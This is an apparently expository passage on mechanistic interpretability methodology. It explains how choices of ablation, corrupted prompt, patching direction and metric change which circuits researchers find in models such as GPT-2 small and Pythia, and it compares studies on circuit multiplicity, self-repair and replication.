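Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that this disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. Noise on the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. The noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt the answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

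Noise distorts results in different directions on different tasks. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLPs that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapped words did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapped numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did.

### What replaces an ablated activation

An ablation should remove what a component contributes, but the model still needs some value in its place.

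| Ablation | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | later components may rely on the usual output |
| Mean | the average over a set of prompts | the average may match no real prompt |
| Resample | the value on another prompt | it brings in information about that prompt |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | the researcher has to fit it |

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components might rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, which zero ablation would remove, and they found the method noisy in practice.

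Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant, so the choice of reference prompts affects what it removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names to remove the information that a name is repeated. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept that information, because every such sentence repeats a name.

Mean ablation can set a head's output to a value the head never produces. If a head writes +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, its mean is 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zero and mean activations both move the model too far from activations that can occur.

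Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model actually produced on another prompt. A head's output from a sentence about Alice carries evidence for "Alice", which can conflict with information from the current prompt elsewhere in the model. Some papers use the term when the other prompt is the clean prompt's corrupted partner, and others when it is a random prompt from the same task.

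Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from any ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement does by misinforming later components or putting them in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the constant a* that does the least damage:

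a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss of the model with the component fixed at a

The constant a* is the replacement value with the lowest expected loss, where loss is the distance from the full model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better, including zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling. When replacements are drawn at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Since a* carries no information about the prompt either, any extra loss from these methods must be due to spoofing.

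For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from random resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. It caused 89% of the loss from patching in the value from a matched prompt with new names, so a good prompt pair gets close to the optimum without any fitting. The rank correlation with the matched-prompt results was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

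Optimal ablation is less suited to small studies. The constant for one head in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, which five prompts can't determine reliably. Like the mean, the constant also preserves whatever is the same for every prompt, such as a signal that the next word is a name.

The choice of ablation can change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits from different groups of inputs. Under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the group they came from, and the difference was significant in every model. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model (p = 0.09 to 0.21). That alone would be weak evidence against a real difference, but under zero ablation the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

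*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation, with corrupted prompts as the reference. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. A study of Llama-3.2-1B alone would have suggested that the choice of ablation hardly matters.

### Which run receives the patch

Researchers can copy clean values into a corrupted run to test sufficiency, or corrupted values into a clean run to test necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising. The table adds a component C to the two imaginary circuits introduced earlier. C produces the answer from the outputs of heads A and B.

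| How C works | Components that denoising finds | Components that noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| OR: C needs only one of them | A, B and C | C |

Both directions always find C, because the answer passes through it, but each direction misses A and B in one of the two cases. Real models contain both structures. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND, and the name movers and their backups behave roughly like an OR.

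The direction of patching also interacts with the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output does not raise the logit, because "Peace" is missing. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring that output is enough to raise it. Changing only the corrupted prompt can therefore make an insufficient head sufficient.

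Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe another difference that matters when researchers patch a whole circuit. If they restore the circuit's components in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit is a stricter test because the signal can travel only through the circuit, though both methods seem to test whether the circuit is enough.

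### Logits, probabilities and false positives

Probability is a poor metric for finding heads that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped sentences, the corrupted run gave "Mary" a probability of 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it with probability but found it with the logit difference. When the corrupted sentences used three new names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they found neither of the two negative name movers with probability.

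The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is cruder still, because it credits only the component that moves the answer past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose it is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.4 on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, and a patch damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit. The logit difference is then 0, so normalised recovery is 3.4 / 7.0 = 0.49. The patch appears to restore half the behaviour, although the model no longer favours either name. Checking each name's logit separately exposes the problem. A corrupted prompt with three new names mostly avoids it, because its logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should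 already be close to zero.

### How firm the 87% is

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in the units they ablated, whether they ablated whole components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether they patched the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues then varied several of these choices on the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study.

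| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Use sentences with the right name second instead of first | higher |
| Average over more three-name sentences for mean ablation | higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | much higher |

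Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. That leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those that the circuit omits. Ablating edges at the specified positions is a closer test of their claim. In that test, the isolated circuit's median preference for the right name was well above 100% of the full model's, so the circuit is missing something that normally weakens that preference.

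The size of the averaging set is a less obvious problem. Wang and colleagues calculated their means from around seven sentences per template, and about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. With one prompt, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation. With four, the average still has a standard error of half the activation's standard deviation across prompts, and this noise can push the model towards particular wrong names. The noise probably explains why the score rises as the set grows, and it fits the lower scores under resample ablation, so the 87% partly measures noise in the averages.

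The score also varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. For a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, replacing ablated edges with mean values gave much higher scores than replacing them with resampled values. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the entire model reduces accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling from an athlete in a different sport supplies a specific wrong answer, and both the ablated model and the isolated circuit then scored 0%. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the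 model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation, even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known algorithms. In one that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. The edge is therefore unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it.

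The correct circuit can depend on the ablation even when the algorithm is fully known. Earlier work tested three automated search methods that used resampling, but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to search for edges and scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three then recovered it perfectly.

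### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

The last row of the table involves the same choice that Wu and colleagues discussed for normalised recovery, and it can change the verdict on a whole circuit. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
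| Circuit as a share of the full model | 90% | 90% | 300% |

The mean of the three ratios is (90 + 90 + 300) / 3 = 160%. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives (3.6 + 1.8 + 0.6) / (4 + 2 + 0.2) = 6.0 / 6.2, or 97%. The circuit greatly overshoots the model by the first figure but is almost perfect by the second. Its largest absolute error is only 0.4, on both the first and third prompts.

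Small samples make this worse because the mean depends heavily on whether they include such a prompt. Suppose 1% of prompts score 20,000%, which is within the range that Miller and colleagues saw, and the rest score 90%. A sample of five has a 95% chance of missing the extreme prompts, and its mean ratio is then 90%. If it includes one, the mean is about 4,070%. A sample of 100 with one extreme prompt has a mean of 289%, still far above the typical 90%, so collecting more prompts does not fully solve the problem.

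Dividing the averages is more stable, but it gives the most weight to prompts on which the model is confident. In the example, the first prompt accounts for 65% of the denominator, and the result of 97% doesn't show that the circuit is three times too strong on the third prompt. With few prompts, researchers can print every pair of values. The median ratio, here 90%, is also a useful check.

The denominator can also be small for a whole dataset. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) divides by the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring examples. For one measure, this gap was only 0.00485, and the normalised effect was negative even though ablating the circuit changed the scores substantially. Dividing one average by another does not solve this problem, and the raw differences are more informative.

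### Different references for different questions

The methods may disagree because they answer different questions, a view Miller and colleagues largely share. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation. One who wants to know how the model selects the right name, given that it will output a name, should use mean ablation. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." On this view, researchers should state their question before choosing a method.

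*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. Its instructions recommend noising to find which components must stay intact, denoising to find which can change the result on their own, and zero ablation when no suitable prompt pair exists.

This reply is convincing for the corrupted prompt and the direction of patching. The two lists of IOI heads don't contradict each other, since one comes from tracing the choice between two names and the other from tracing the names themselves. The reply is less convincing for zero ablation, because Li and Janson's results suggest that most of the measured damage comes from the zeros themselves, which no one is trying to study. It doesn't excuse a noisy average over four prompts or a ratio with a tiny denominator, since these make an estimate unreliable whatever the question. A circuit made of edges also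 needs an edge test, regardless of what the researcher wants to know.

Some findings hold across the corruptions and ablations tested. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition in 100% of cases, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the value from a matched prompt. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting repeated sequences for a protein language model and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

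Most small studies have enough compute to test a second corrupted prompt. For GPT-2 small, this takes 145 more runs per pair if the clean activations are already saved. If the top-ranked head changes, the researcher should report both rankings and how the two corrupted prompts differ.

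## When different analyses find different circuits

Two teams can study the same behaviour carefully and still report different circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with an example. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 each explained how small neural networks learn group multiplication, a rule for combining two operations into one, such as two rearrangements of a list. Both papers passed peer review, but their explanations contradicted each other, and readers could not compare the two directly because the experiments used different methods. In 2025 a third paper brought both explanations into one framework and concluded that each was partly right.

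Two analyses can find different circuits even if neither team made a mistake. The model may have more than one way to produce the answer, or more than one explanation may pass the tests. The teams may also have used settings that pick out different parts of the same mechanism.

### Heads that take over after an ablation

Backup heads, such as those that replaced the ablated name movers in the IOI circuit, make a circuit depend on how the researcher looks for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how common such compensation is, using a simple sum:

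self-repair = change in the logit after the ablation + the head's direct contribution before it

If a head adds 2 to a token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. Many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B showed this self-repair on ordinary text, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still changed the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

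Redundancy also makes it unclear which component is responsible for a behavior, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out. A researcher could name the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the layer that compensates when the first is ablated. Measuring direct effects will identify the first layer, while ablating several layers together may identify both.

Some of this apparent repair may happen without any other head taking over. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a negative name mover subtracts half of what the name mover adds, so together they contribute 1.5. Ablating the name mover removes its 3 but also the 1.5 that the other head was subtracting, so the logit falls by only 1.5. The model seems to have repaired half the damage, although no other head has started to copy the name.

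*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads are counterweights, which already push against the answer in the clean model. It proposes a relation between the size of an intervention and the response of other heads, and on IOI all seven heads that followed the relation were counterweights. Researchers can distinguish counterweights from backup heads by examining the clean run, where backup heads contribute little.

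### Several explanations of one small network

Even without such redundancy, the usual tests may accept several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test every candidate. They trained small MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons. With two inputs and one output, it has 18 connections and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of them. GPT-2 small has far too many edges to search this way.

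They found more than one perfect answer at every stage:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly when the researchers intervened on it.
- A single algorithm matched several different places in the network.

An invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has inputs A and B, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and output h1 − 2 × h2.

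| Inputs | h1 = A + B | h2 = 1 only if both are 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row of the truth table. In the first, h1 records whether at least one input is true, h2 records whether both are, and the output combines them into "at least one but not both". In the second, h1 equals 1 when exactly one input is true, so h1 already computes XOR and the output passes it on.

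An intervention can distinguish between these readings. When both inputs are 1, replacing h1 with 1, its value when only one input is true, makes the output 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as false. If h1 carried the finished answer, the output would have been true, so only the reading that combines the two neurons fits this result.

Méloux and colleagues used interventions like this one to test algorithms and still found several that scored perfectly. For XOR, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found flawless implementations of both in the same network. Interventions therefore narrow down the possible explanations but don't always leave just one.

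These are toy networks, and a language model's richer behaviour might rule out more candidate explanations. But the number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues also question whether researchers need a unique explanation. Any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the model may be enough if that is all they want, but a rival explanation with the same score is a problem if they claim to have found the mechanism.

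### One task under 15,840 settings

In a language model, researchers can only sample the possible circuits, for example by repeating an analysis with different settings. Mahale (2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint from August, to find out whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The answer would matter if companies used circuits as evidence in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI.

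Mahale fixed the plan and decision rules before running the main experiment. The settings, all taken from published implementations, covered the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a conclusion about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

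Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a conclusion. In the other 52.3%, no circuit met the required threshold. Mahale discarded 78% of the settings that used sufficiency as the metric, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much is lost when the circuit is removed. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining settings instead of the planned 25%.

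Among the survivors, the median pair of circuits had an edge overlap of 4%, and 73.2% of pairs led to different conclusions. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of settings, was a large circuit concentrated in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was a small circuit concentrated in late layers.

| What both analyses have in common | Pairs with different conclusions |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
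| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

A small change in the table means that analysts who agreed on that setting alone, even if it were the metric, would still disagree. The setting may still be harmful, because the other settings can vary while it is fixed.

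Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, as the last row shows. The analysis returned a 10-edge circuit for 2,492 settings and a 10,000-edge circuit for 2,067. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the "early layers" result, and they account for about 87% of the settings that did. The early-layer and late-layer results therefore conflict partly because some circuits include a large share of the model and others include almost none of it.

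Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the found ones and ran them through the same program. Among circuits of equal size, the found circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%, so the search does extract information about the model. Over all pairs, however, the random circuits disagreed less often than the found ones, at 67.7% against 73.2%, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP in the model and so always leads to the same conclusion.

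Both of these figures include the circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which can't disagree. Without them, the published counts give about 45% for found circuits and 70% for random ones. Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up 87% of that comparison, so it provides little evidence about circuits of moderate size.

Mahale also examined whether circuits with different edges get the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa:

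kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if two circuits' failures were unrelated. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but their accuracies alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different versions of one mechanism.

### Different edges with similar performance

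Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears early in the prompt, and the model must continue a later A B C with D. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, plus a control set for which they drew words in proportion to their frequency. Copying requires the same computation for common and rare words, so a difference in computation can't explain any difference between the circuits.

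One study used ACDC, a search method that removes an edge if resampling it changes the model's output by less than a set amount. It found 75 circuits, using five Pythia models, five sets of words and three independent samples of each set. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits for words in different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the difference came from repeating the search.

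In their main test, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band.

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

In Pythia-1.4b, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own frequency band and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency in any model was 81%. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three samples.

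Circuits from repeated samples of one band also performed equally well on each other's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. This held in Pythia-1.4b even though only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples. In a test that did not rely on the circuits, the researchers moved the model's internal state from one prompt to another. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

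A null result is convincing only if the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In all six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only about 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The pipeline can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

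Some of the circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. They may be right, but a circuit that loses 20 points on another group of words is an incomplete account of copying. Circuits for a second task, subject-verb agreement, also transferred broadly, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

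A looser test would have hidden much of the variation. When the researchers kept only the edges shared by all five conditions, Pythia-1.4b's accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one shared edge. The increase was 22 points in the smallest model. These figures are for the shared edges, not complete circuits, but they show that keeping whole components can make a very incomplete list of edges look nearly perfect.

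### Why the two studies disagree about function

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Mahale | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small on IOI | five Pythia models on copying and agreement |
| What varied | the settings of the analysis | the frequency of the words and the sample |
| Search method | edge attribution patching and variants | mainly ACDC |
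| Accuracy of the circuits | from 51% to 95%, rising with size | at least 80% of the model's own on copying, except in the smallest model |
| Measure of function | whether circuits get the same examples right | accuracy on prompts from another condition |

Because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method mostly fixed, their result doesn't show that circuits from different methods do the same job. In the first of two limited checks, they moved to a neighbouring threshold, which changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. In the second, they used EAP-IG and got substantially different edges, but there was still no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. Mahale's grid covers a much wider range of choices.

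Many of Mahale's circuits, however, may not perform the task. The smallest, with 10 edges, were right on about 51% of examples, which is no better than guessing if the score only compares the two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will succeed on different examples. A third of the surviving settings produced these 10-edge circuits. Nearly every setting passed the comprehensiveness criterion, which does not require a circuit to work on its own.

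The search method may have contributed because it ranks edges separately, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. At the sizes that ACDC chose, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models.

Poor circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including those with high accuracy. The choice of measure probably matters as well. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name on IOI, so a circuit's errors mostly reflect what the search left out. Two circuits could share a core mechanism but omit different minor edges and fail on different prompts, which would make kappa low.

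The copying circuits might also have a low kappa. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but circuits with the reported accuracies would agree on roughly 76% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies may therefore have found a similar pattern, though one emphasised that accuracy transfers and the other that errors do not match.

The role of the model and task remains open. IOI in GPT-2 small involves backup heads and heads that lower the correct answer's logit, so a search might have more ways to assemble a circuit for it than for simple copying. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the IOI study in Pythia-160m. A more direct test would calculate both measures on the same circuits, after excluding circuits that can't perform the task.

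### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random circuit of the same size might score as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows with 95% confidence that a circuit is better than at least 97% of such sets. The test is easy to pass, though, because random edges often do not connect the input to the output.

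Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), made the comparison stricter by building random circuits from complete paths between input and output. They drew 100 for each comparison and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the published circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges.

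They also designed three stricter tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

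Two circuits built into models by hand behaved as expected. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one for repeating sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed the minimality test. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than passed none of the three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

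The equivalence test needs care in small studies, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference. Shi and colleagues counted a circuit and the model as equivalent if each had a 40% to 60% chance of outscoring the other. Suppose a circuit scores lower than the model on all five of a study's prompts. If the two are equivalent by this standard, the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction can be as high as 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.088. This is above 0.05, so the circuit passes. With fewer than seven prompts, no circuit can fail. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

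The drop in performance from removing a circuit is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Replacing activations with those from matched corrupted prompts hurt performance more when applied to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit than when applied to the entire model. This did not happen when activations were set to zero instead, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

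### Keeping the edges that analyses agree on

If different settings give different circuits, researchers can report the edges that recur. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied this idea to attribution graphs, which show how learned features in a model influence one another on one prompt. Researchers normally prune such a graph with one threshold for features and another for edges. Parekh pruned each graph under several pairs of thresholds and gave every edge a stability score:

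s(edge) = number of pruned graphs that contain the edge / number of pruned graphs

The consensus circuit contains only edges with a score of 1. Parekh treats other edges that appear in at least half of the graphs as possible alternatives, and the rest as noise.

The settings need to differ in which edges they keep, not just how many. If each threshold pair only adds edges to the previous graph, the consensus is just the smallest graph. Parekh avoided this by pairing a strict threshold for features with a loose one for edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings on prompts about simple facts, the pruned graphs overlapped by about a third on average. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the graphs combined, but kept 81% of the total influence in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B.

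Patching provides some causal support for the consensus features. On 20 prompts, transferring them moved the output 57% as far as transferring every feature that appeared in any graph. Transferring the same number of random features moved it 20% as far. Surprisingly, features chosen to match the consensus features in influence moved it only about 5% as far, so influence may poorly predict the effect of patching.

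Parekh varied only the pruning thresholds on a precomputed graph. An edge with a perfect score could still disappear with a different corrupted prompt, ablation or metric, and those choices produced much of the variation in Mahale's study.

Keeping only the components that every analysis finds can leave a circuit that doesn't work. Suppose a model needs head A and either head B or head C. Two analyses find A and B, and a third finds A and C. Only A appears in all three, and A alone fails. Keeping the heads that most of the analyses found gives A and B, which works. But if the model had three alternatives to choose from and each analysis found a different one, the majority rule would also leave only A.

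The copying circuits showed this problem on a larger scale. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges shared by all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model but the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches, or five for models with at least a billion parameters, and keeping the edges that most of the searches select. Researchers should then test the combined circuit, because no single search has shown that it works.

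### Replication and its pitfalls

Replication by another team can expose choices that the original team made without noticing. In conflicts like the one over group multiplication, the most informative replication applies each team's method to the other's networks. If the answer changes with the method, the networks probably don't differ in the way the papers suggest. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* notes that replications and negative results often remain in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, and proposes a shared platform where researchers could attach them to the original claims.

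Agreement with a published circuit is weaker evidence when the replicator already knows the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this with an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025. They gave the agent the components of six published circuits and let it run experiments to work out what each component does. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

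When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit directly, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. They then mixed shuffled values into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell sharply only when shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix, so it used the experiments to some extent. Its success at lower noise levels could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data. Human researchers who have read Wang and colleagues' paper face the same problem. A second team therefore provides stronger evidence if it completes its analysis before seeing the first team's list.

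The published answer can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. If replications were scored by their agreement with the earlier study, the agent's better description would count as an error.

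They also tested whether heads with the same supposed role can replace each other, to avoid relying on published answers. They swapped the weights of two heads in the same circuit and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1. A high score means that swaps within a group change the predictions little compared with swaps between groups. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03, and its best attempt reached 0.12.

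## Measuring whether two models share a circuit

A researcher who finds that head 6.9 of GPT-2 small (head 9 in layer 6) matters for a task cannot check whether the result holds in another model by looking at its head 6.9, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping heads 3 and 9 along with their weights would not change the model's behaviour. Which head performs a function depends on the random values at the start of training, so the same function can end up in heads with different numbers in two training runs of one architecture. The numbers correspond only if one model is a further-trained version of the other.

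*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* compared attention statistics for single heads across models, after grouping the heads by depth. Agreement was 0.99 between base models and versions derived from them, 0.82 between models that shared an architecture but came from different families, and 0.37 between different architectures. It fell to zero when the researchers shuffled each model's heads before grouping them. Models with the same architecture therefore seem to distribute kinds of attention over their layers in similar ways. The comparison doesn't match individual heads between models or show what any head does for a task.

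### Differences between architectures

GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 in 32. To compare layers across models of different depths, researchers commonly divide each layer's number by the model's total number of layers, so that layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) did this when pooling results from five models. The rescaling assumes that models perform the same step at the same relative depth, which is not always true. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons specific to programming constructs such as loops. These neurons stood out most in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and in layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, which has 32. The peaks are therefore about 60% to 70% of the way through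 the first model and 20% through the second.

Attention heads also differ in structure between models. In GPT-2 small, each head has its own query, key and value weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share one set of key and value weights. Patching a key or value there changes four heads at once, unless the software first makes a separate copy for each head. Patching a head's output still changes only that head.

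The possible edges differ too. In GPT-2, the MLP in each layer reads the stream after attention has added to it. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input:

GPT-2: MLP input = stream + attention output

Pythia: MLP input = stream

A head in Pythia cannot affect the MLP in its own layer. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but it has 32,347 edges instead of 32,491 because it lacks the 144 connections from heads to the MLP in the same layer. If a circuit in GPT-2 small uses one of those connections, Pythia-160M must perform that step another way.

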